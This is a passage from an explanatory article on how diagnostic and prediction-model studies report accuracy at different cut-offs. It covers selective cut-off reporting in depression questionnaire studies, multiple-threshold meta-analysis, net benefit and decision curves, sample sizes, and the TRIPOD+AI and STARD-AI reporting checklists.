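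The two analyses gave similar sensitivities at a cut-off of 10, but at other cut-offs they differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. In the published results, sensitivity even rose with the cut-off over part of the range, which is impossible in complete data. This happened because researchers tended to report lower cut-offs, which catch more cases, when the PHQ-9 missed many cases at 10, and higher ones when it found nearly all of them. The published figures for high cut-offs therefore came mostly from samples in which the questionnaire was unusually sensitive.

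Neupane, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Selective cutoff reporting in studies of the accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, repeated the comparison with 30 PHQ-9 studies and 11,773 participants:

| Cut-off | Studies that published it | Sensitivity, published results | Sensitivity, all data | Specificity, published results | Specificity, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 87% | 96% | 72% | 62% |
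| 8 | 12 | 87% | 92% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 26 | 82% | 83% | 86% | 85% |
| 11 | 15 | 83% | 76% | 88% | 88% |
| 12 | 16 | 73% | 69% | 91% | 91% |
| 13 | 9 | 70% | 60% | 95% | 93% |

A clinic that relied on the published results would think it could raise the cut-off from 10 to 11 without missing more cases. According to the full data, it would miss seven more of every 100 people with depression. Neupane and colleagues describe the specificities in the published and full data as similar, which is true at cut-offs of 7 and above, but at a cut-off of 6 the published figure was ten percentage points too high.

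Most of the differences are imprecise, with confidence intervals that include zero. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the errors run in the direction expected if authors chose which cut-offs to report based on their results. The nine studies with a best cut-off below 10 reported cut-offs averaging 8.8, while the six with a best cut-off above 10 reported cut-offs averaging 11.8. The bias was smaller than in the 2017 analysis, perhaps because reporting had improved, but the newer analysis also excluded six of the original 13 studies.

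Selective reporting had less effect on the Edinburgh scale. In 19 studies with 3,637 participants, Neupane and colleagues found that published sensitivities were within three percentage points of those from the full data at every cut-off up to 13. The scale has no single standard cut-off, so authors usually report results for several cut-offs between 10 and 13, regardless of which did best in their sample.

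At cut-offs above 13, the published sensitivities were 8 to 20 points too high, but few studies reported these cut-offs. The figures for 17 and 18 came from one study with 19 cases of depression, and every confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity included zero. The bias at high cut-offs could therefore be large or absent.

Even the standard cut-offs were first based on small samples. The study that established a cut-off of 10 for the PHQ-9 included 41 people with major depression, and the one that proposed 10 or 13 for the Edinburgh scale included 24 definite or probable cases. Later analyses of full data confirmed 10 for the PHQ-9 but found that 11 gave the highest combined sensitivity and specificity for the Edinburgh scale.

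### Pooled figures that belong to no cut-off

Some reviewers take one result from each study, whatever its cut-off, and average the results. Suppose one PHQ-9 study reports 92% sensitivity and 75% specificity at a cut-off of 8, and an equally large study reports 69% and 91% at a cut-off of 12, with both results matching the full data. The averages are 80.5% sensitivity and 83% specificity, but no PHQ-9 cut-off in the full data has both values.

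Statisticians usually average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives about 83% and 85%. These happen to match the accuracy at 10, a cut-off neither study used. If three studies had used 8 and one had used 12, the result would be 88% and 80%, close to the accuracy at 9. The result depends on how many studies used each cut-off, and a doctor cannot tell from it which score to act on. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical comparison of statistical methods for multiple cut-off diagnostic test accuracy*, call such combined estimates clinically meaningless.

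In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Models*, Rasouli, Najafi and colleagues (2026) combined 58 studies of models that predict heart attacks, strokes and related events. They report a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 66% for the Framingham Risk Score, a long-established American model. They acknowledge that the studies used different cut-offs, such as 7.5% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 10% for Framingham, and that pooling across them can introduce bias.

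Rasouli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cut-offs made little difference for most models. One of their checks supports this for Framingham, since using only results at the 10% cut-off gave a sensitivity of 78%. The other check is unsound as they describe it, because they looked for a negative correlation between sensitivity and the false positive rate (one minus specificity). Lowering a cut-off raises both, so differences in cut-off should produce a positive correlation across studies.

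The 79% is also higher than the review's pooled sensitivity for Framingham in either sex, which is 62% in men and 64% in women. In any one group of patients, the overall sensitivity must lie between those for men and women, so the three estimates must come from different sets of studies. A doctor would expect the model to miss 21 of every 100 events based on the overall figure, but 36 to 38 based on the separate figures.

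### Estimating accuracy at every cut-off

Multiple-threshold meta-analysis avoids this confusion by keeping each cut-off attached to its results. The version that Steinhauser and colleagues developed uses all the reported cut-offs to estimate the score curves of people with and without the condition. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, the log odds of a negative result rise in a straight line with the cut-off *t*:

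$$\ln\frac{Sp}{1-Sp} = a_0 + b_0\,t \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{1-Se}{Se} = a_1 + b_1\,t$$

The analyst fits both lines to all the studies at once, then reads off the sensitivity and specificity at any cut-off. The lines can differ between studies because the patients and interviews differ. *Comparison of Different Methods for the Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* describes the recommended version, in which the two lines can shift up or down separately for each study, but both slopes must change by the same amount within a study.

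The PHQ-9 figures show the principle. Drawing the lines through the full-data results at 8 and 12 gives *b*₀ = 0.30 and *b*₁ = 0.41, and these predictions for other cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Predicted sensitivity | Sensitivity, all data | Predicted specificity | Specificity, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 55% | 54% |
| 10 | 83% | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| 14 | 49% | 54% | 95% | 95% |
| 15 | 39% | 47% | 96% | 96% |

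The predictions are very accurate at cut-offs from 5 to 10, but predicted sensitivity is five points too low at 14 and eight points too low at 15. A real analysis would use more than two cut-offs, but it would still depend on the assumed shape of the curves where results are scarce.

Jones and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the data determine how to transform the scores before fitting the curves. A third method, by Hoyer and Kuss, borrows from survival analysis and treats the score at which a person's result changes like the time at which a patient dies. Negeri and colleagues tested all three on 22 studies of the Edinburgh scale. They gave each method only the published results and compared its estimates with a separate analysis of the full data at each cut-off from 7 to 15:

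| Method applied to published results | Average difference in sensitivity (largest) | Average difference in specificity (largest) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis at each cut-off | 5 points (9) | 6 points (14) |
| Steinhauser and colleagues | 2 points (5) | 1 point (3) |
| Hoyer and Kuss | 2 points (4) | 2 points (3) |
| Jones and colleagues | 1 point (2) | 1 point (3) |

All three methods recovered most of the unreported results, at least over this range. Across the whole scale from 0 to 30, the methods agreed less well with each other. Their AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 with the published results and from 0.83 to 0.95 with the full data, so the disagreement came mainly from each method's assumptions rather than from the missing results.

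These methods also need enough studies that report several cut-offs. A study that reports only one adds a single point to each line, which isn't enough to estimate that study's slopes. Seven of the 30 PHQ-9 studies reported only one. Negeri and colleagues had to leave out 25 Edinburgh scale studies because their researchers had collected the scores and diagnoses but never published the scale's accuracy at any cut-off.

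## What should a study report so that readers can judge other cut-offs?

If a study publishes each patient's predicted risk and whether the patient had the condition, readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV at any cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues published these data for the 894 women in the ADNEX validation, although they could not release the full records for privacy reasons. Most studies publish only summaries, and some summaries are much more useful than others to readers considering a different cut-off.

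### The STRATOS recommendations

Van Calster and colleagues wrote for the STRATOS initiative, an international group that produces guidance on statistical methods. Their assessment of 32 performance measures appeared in a journal as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They recommend that every study of a prediction model include four items:

| Recommended item | What a reader can learn from it about another cut-off |
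|---|---|
| AUC | Nothing specific, since it measures how well the model ranks patients overall |
| Calibration plot | The real risk of patients whose predicted risk is at that cut-off |
| Net benefit, with a decision curve | Whether using the model there is better than treating everyone or no one |
| Plot of predicted risks, separately for people with and without the condition | Roughly how many people in each group would change sides |

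The calibration plot matters even to a reader who keeps the original cut-off. Averaged over the 894 women, the odds of malignancy were about 2.25 times what ADNEX predicted. A predicted risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, therefore corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 20%.

A study may also report sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with NPV, descriptively, as long as it gives both figures in the pair. Van Calster and colleagues advise against measures that combine the two-by-two table into one number, such as the percentage correctly classified, the Youden index and the F1 score (an average of sensitivity and PPV that is popular in machine learning). F1 ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which outcome counts as the condition. For ADNEX at 10%, F1 is 0.82 if malignant tumours count as the condition and 0.76 if benign ones do.

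### Calculating net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false positives on the same scale. Compared with treating nobody, treating the people who test positive gives a group of *N* patients a gain of *TP* × *B* − *FP* × *H*, where *B* and *H* are the benefit and harm in the decision threshold formula. Dividing by *N* × *B* expresses that gain in true positives per patient. At a decision threshold *t*, *H*/*B* equals *t*/(1 − *t*), so:

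$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive. ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among the 894 women:

$$\frac{414}{894} - \frac{164}{894} \times \frac{1}{9} = 0.463 - 0.020 = 0.443$$

The net benefit would be 0.428 if all 894 women had extensive surgery (434 true positives and 460 false positives) and zero if none did. ADNEX is better than either policy, but its net benefit is only 0.014 higher than that of surgery for everyone. That difference is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra false positives, or to sparing 130 women per 1,000 a needlessly extensive operation without missing any more cancers.

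### When a wrong model scores better than the correct one

A performance measure is "proper" if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives every patient's correct risk. Net benefit is proper, but at most cut-offs sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV and the summary measures calculated from them are not. The percentage correctly classified is proper at a cut-off of 50%, and the Youden index is proper when the cut-off equals the prevalence, but clinicians rarely have reason to use those cut-offs.

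Van Calster and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, in which they knew everyone's true risk. About 30% of people had the condition, and the cut-off was 10%. One of the wrong models underestimated everybody's risk and predicted only about half as many cases as occurred. The numbers of missed cases and false positives below follow from their published averages:

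| | Correct model | Model with risks too low |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 41% | 61% |
| Youden index | 0.135 | 0.334 |
| F1 score | 0.500 | 0.559 |
| Missed cases per 1,000 people | 8 | 58 |
| False positives per 1,000 people | 584 | 331 |
| Net benefit | 0.231 | 0.210 |

Underestimating everyone's risk has the same effect as raising the cut-off. The wrong model called people positive only if their true risk was about 23% or more, so it made 203 fewer errors per 1,000 people but missed 50 more cases. Choosing a 10% threshold means considering a missed case nine times as bad as a false positive, so the 50 missed cases outweigh the 253 false positives avoided. Treating everyone without using a model would have a net benefit of 0.227, which is higher than the wrong model's, even though the model classified 50% more people correctly.

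### ADNEX before and after recalibration

The same thing happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to correct its underestimated risks. These are the results at the 10% cut-off:

| | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| NPV | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| Correctly classified | 79.4% | 69.1% |
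| Youden index | 0.597 | 0.399 |
| F1 score | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Missed cancers | 20 | 7 |
| False positives | 164 | 269 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The recalibrated model found 13 more cancers and produced 105 more false positives, or about eight false positives per additional cancer. A clinician with a 10% threshold accepts up to nine, so recalibration was a very small improvement. A researcher who relied on the percentage correctly classified, the Youden index or F1 would nevertheless reject the recalibrated model and keep the one whose predicted risks were too low.

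This is a strong argument against the summary measures but a weak one against the pairs. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, so a reader who sees both can tell that the model now finds more cancers and causes more false alarms. The reader goes wrong only by looking at one figure alone or by adding the two together as if they mattered equally. A reader who also knows the prevalence *p* can calculate net benefit from the pair:

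$$\text{Net benefit} = Se \times p - (1 - Sp)(1 - p) \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Readers cannot work out the numbers of true and false positives from net benefit alone. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, points out that two models can have the same net benefit with different numbers of each. The two versions of ADNEX have nearly equal net benefits, 0.443 and 0.444, but using one of them would send 118 more women for extensive surgery, which a hospital short of specialist surgeons would want to know. Where a guideline ties a cut-off to an action, a study should therefore report the four recommended items and, at that cut-off, at least one pair of measures, either sensitivity and specificity or the positive and negative predictive values.

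### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the decision threshold. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) explain how to draw one in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*. The analyst picks a threshold, uses it both as the model's cut-off and to weight false positives, calculates net benefit, and repeats this across a reasonable range of thresholds. The plot also includes a curve for treating everyone and a flat line at zero for treating no one. The best policy at any threshold is the one with the highest net benefit.

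The sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues published for ADNEX at six cut-offs are enough to calculate points on such a curve. The net benefits below are in true positives per 1,000 women, 410 of whom had a malignant tumour:

| Cut-off | ADNEX, threshold equal to the cut-off | Extensive surgery for all, same threshold | ADNEX, threshold fixed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 387 | 372 | 376 |
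| 10% | 378 | 344 | 378 |
| 20% | 352 | 263 | 368 |
| 31% | 321 | 145 | 351 |
| 41% | 291 | 0 | 332 |
| 50% | 253 | −180 | 305 |

The second and third columns form the decision curve. In every row, ADNEX has a higher net benefit than operating on everyone, and the difference grows as the threshold rises. The net benefit of ADNEX falls as the threshold rises because each false positive counts for more, so readers should compare policies within a row rather than choose the threshold with the highest net benefit.

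The last column applies to a clinician who still accepts nine false positives per cancer but uses a different cut-off. Using 20% instead of 10% loses the equivalent of ten true positives per 1,000 women. At a cut-off of 41% or 50%, the result is worse than the 344 from operating extensively on everyone, so a hospital that left its software at a default of 50% would do better to ignore the model.

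A test can also be useful to some doctors and useless to others. Vickers and colleagues give an invented example of 100 men with a raised level of prostate specific antigen, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Using the marker instead of biopsying every man spares 28 men a biopsy but misses three aggressive cancers. For a doctor who would biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer, biopsying every man has the higher net benefit, at 0.167 compared with 0.164. At thresholds above about 11%, the marker is better. Readers cannot tell this from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% without further calculation.

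Hoessly proves a rule for where the lines cross. Using a test is better than treating everyone if the proportion of people with a negative result who have the condition is below the decision threshold, and better than treating no one if the PPV is above it. Three of the 28 men with a negative marker (10.7%) had cancer, so using the marker is better than treating everyone only at thresholds above 10.7%. For ADNEX at 10%, 6.3% of women with a negative result had cancer and the PPV was 71.6%, so it meets both conditions. A reader who has the PPV and NPV at a stated cut-off can easily check both conditions.

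The rule also explains how poor calibration causes harm. If a model underestimates risk, people who need treatment fall below the cut-off, and at low thresholds using the model may be worse than treating everyone. If it overestimates risk, too many healthy people fall above the cut-off, and at high thresholds using it may be worse than treating no one. Vickers and colleagues describe a British comparison in which the Framingham model of cardiovascular risk had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off. QRISK, a model developed in Britain, did better.

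But passing both tests does not prove the cut-off is in the right place, because the PPV can be far above the risk of patients who only just test positive. The calibration plot is a better guide to their risk.

### Objections to net benefit

The most common complaint about net benefit is that the weight for false positives is subjective. Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers need only a plausible range. In their prostate biopsy example, a urologist rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and above 20%, because few patients at that risk would refuse a biopsy. If a model is better than the alternatives across the whole range, nobody has to agree on an exact value. If clinicians cannot name even a rough range, they have no way to act on a predicted risk, whether or not a study reports net benefit.

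This answer works well for ADNEX, which was better than both default policies throughout the 5% to 40% range that clinicians gave. It works less well when the curves cross inside the range, as they do for the prostate marker, because the choice of test then depends on whose threshold is used.

Patients do not set the range of thresholds, although the decision affects them most. Vickers and colleagues argue that a wide enough range covers differences between patients, and that the curve is for deciding whether doctors should use a model at all, which leaves each patient free to decide about treatment. They concede that net benefit assumes people act on their thresholds. An anxious doctor may order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk, so only a study of what doctors do with the model can measure its real effect.

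Using the model may also require a burdensome test. Suppose a model needs a magnetic resonance scan, and a urologist would order at most 30 scans to find one aggressive cancer, even if the scan were perfect. The analyst then subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit. A deduction of that size would eliminate ADNEX's lead of 0.014 over operating on everyone, but ADNEX uses ultrasound, which women with an ovarian mass normally have anyway.

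Statisticians disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues say that intervals contradict the principles of decision analysis, under which the policy with the highest expected benefit is the best choice even if the estimate is uncertain. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty because the observed value varies from sample to sample. An interval is useful to anyone deciding whether to collect more data, provided it is for the difference in net benefit between two policies. Calculated from the published counts, the net benefit of using ADNEX is 0.014 higher than that of surgery for everyone, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.025.

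#### Expected cost

Expected cost is an alternative that adds up the harm from errors. The analyst multiplies the share of patients who are false negatives by the cost of a false negative, does the same for false positives, and adds the results. If a missed cancer costs nine times as much as a false positive, the expected cost of ADNEX at 10% is:

$$\frac{9 \times 20 + 1 \times 164}{894} = 0.385$$

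Expected cost and net benefit always rank two models in the same order if the patients, cut-offs and weights are the same. But net benefit uses the decision threshold as the cut-off, while expected cost, as Van Calster and colleagues describe it, uses whichever cut-off gives the lowest expected cost in the data. That cut-off was 6% for the original ADNEX and 15% for the recalibrated version, with an expected cost of 0.355 for both.

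Expected cost therefore did not show that the original model underestimated risk. A hospital using that model would reach an expected cost of 0.355 only if it knew to lower its cut-off from 10% to 6%. Expected cost suits tests such as FIT, whose results are not probabilities, but the chosen cut-off needs checking in new patients.

### Tables and plots by cut-off

Many studies show an ROC curve, but it is little help in judging a particular cut-off unless the authors mark the cut-offs on it. In a review of 86 studies that tested prediction models on new patients, 52 (60%) showed ROC curves without any cut-offs, and one study marked a few cut-offs on its curve.

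A classification plot lets readers judge other cut-offs by plotting sensitivity and specificity, or PPV and NPV, against the cut-off. It shows how quickly each measure changes near a guideline cut-off, which a single pair of percentages cannot show. Van Calster and colleagues consider the plot acceptable but not essential.

Hoessly proposes a different plot, the PPV curve, as a companion to the decision curve. It shows the PPV at each threshold, with a diagonal line where the PPV equals the threshold. Wherever the curve is above the diagonal, using the model is better than treating no one. The link comes from another way of writing net benefit, where *s* is the share of patients who test positive:

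$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{s}{1-t}\,(PPV - t)$$

For ADNEX at 10%, this is 0.647 / 0.9 × (0.716 − 0.1), which again gives 0.443. A second, dotted line marks the PPV above which using the model is better than treating everyone. At the 10% cut-off, this PPV is 69.6%, only two percentage points below the observed 71.6%.

Hoessly drew both kinds of plot for patients with heart attacks and for seriously ill hospital patients, comparing a detailed model with a simple one in each group. At high thresholds, the decision curves approach zero and are hard to tell apart, while the PPV curves remain easy to read. But a PPV curve does not show how many cases the model misses. A model that flags one very sick patient in a thousand could be far above the diagonal and still be almost useless.

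For readers who want to do their own calculations, a table is better than any of these plots because it gives exact numbers. It is most useful when it gives the four counts (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives) at the guideline cut-off and at several others. From these counts, a reader can calculate sensitivity, specificity, the two predictive values, the likelihood ratio for each band of scores, and net benefit at any decision threshold. Authors should choose the cut-offs before they see the results, since the depression studies show how badly selective reporting can mislead.

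### How many patients does a precise estimate need?

A table with many rows is of little value if the figures in it are very uncertain. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, derive the number of patients needed for each figure. All four are proportions, so the number of people in the denominator must be at least:

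$$n = \frac{P(1-P)}{SE^2}$$

Here *P* is the expected value, and *SE* is the standard error, which is the width of the 95% confidence interval divided by 3.92. Whittle and colleagues suggest a width of ten percentage points or less. For sensitivity, *n* is the number of people with the condition, so dividing it by the prevalence gives the total number to recruit.

Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will need breathing support or critical care, or die. About 43% of patients do. An interval ten points wide requires these totals:

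| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 338 | 423 | 933 |
| 30% | 413 | 675 | 579 | 614 |

A study large enough to measure sensitivity at one cut-off may be much too small at another. The expected sensitivity is 98.8% at a cut-off of 10% and 86.7% at 30%. A proportion close to 100% varies less by chance, so the formula gives a smaller sample size for the 10% cut-off. But the 42 patients it gives are too few, because the formula is unreliable for proportions so close to 100%. Only about 19 of them would deteriorate, and even if the model flagged all 19, an exact confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 82% to 100%.

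In this example the problem would not arise in practice, because the study needs 949 patients to estimate one aspect of calibration precisely. Whittle and colleagues expect calibration to determine the required sample size in most studies. They also advise researchers to plan for a range of cut-offs, and do not endorse reporting these figures unless there is a clinical, economic or biological reason for the cut-off.

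Studies of rare conditions need to be far larger. In the Scottish study of FIT in people with symptoms, 2% of patients had bowel cancer, and sensitivity was 86.7% at a cut-off of 10 micrograms per gram. By the same formula, a confidence interval ten percentage points wide would require about 178 cancers, or 9,100 patients. The study was one of the larger ones, but it had only 105 cancers among 5,381 patients. At a cut-off of 400, where sensitivity was 53.3%, an interval of the same width would require nearly 20,000 patients.

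Researchers often ignore such calculations. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reviewed 119 studies published in July 2020, and only nine justified their sample size. Those studies developed new models, so the share could differ among studies that test existing ones.

### What the reporting checklists require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main checklist that medical journals use for reports of prediction models. Item 15 requires authors to explain any classification and "how the thresholds were identified", but it applies only to studies that develop a model. A study that tests an existing model must specify its performance measures and give confidence intervals. No item explicitly requires it to state the cut-off, although a strict editor could argue that specifying a sensitivity includes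 giving the cut-off it was measured at.

This gap is odd because hospitals rely on tests of existing models to decide whether to adopt them. TRIPOD+AI also does not prescribe how researchers should evaluate a model, so authors who choose a cut-off by maximising the Youden index comply with item 15 as long as they say so. Collins and colleagues refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, for judging whether a study's methods are sound. Its final version has 18 questions about model evaluation.

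The STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic tests is more explicit about cut-offs. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, item 12 of the 2015 version covers the definition of cut-offs for a positive result, and item 24 covers estimates of accuracy with confidence intervals. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the checklist to tests that use AI. The 2015 requirement on cut-offs appears to stand, because that item is not among the four that *AUDIT-AI*, a research team's copy of the new checklist, identifies as revised.

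Neither version requires the title or abstract to report sensitivity and specificity together. Item 1, as reproduced in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, calls for "at least one measure of accuracy". An abstract that gives a sensitivity of 95% but no specificity or cut-off would satisfy this item.

Evidence on compliance is patchy. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared articles in the journal *Radiology* from 2015 with articles from 2019, when STARD was compulsory. The share that stated their objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that reported whether patients were recruited consecutively, at random or by convenience rose from 56% to 93%. With only 66 articles and no comparison journal, the study cannot show that the rule caused the improvement. Researchers published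 a scoring system for measuring compliance with TRIPOD+AI only in December 2025 (*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025)).
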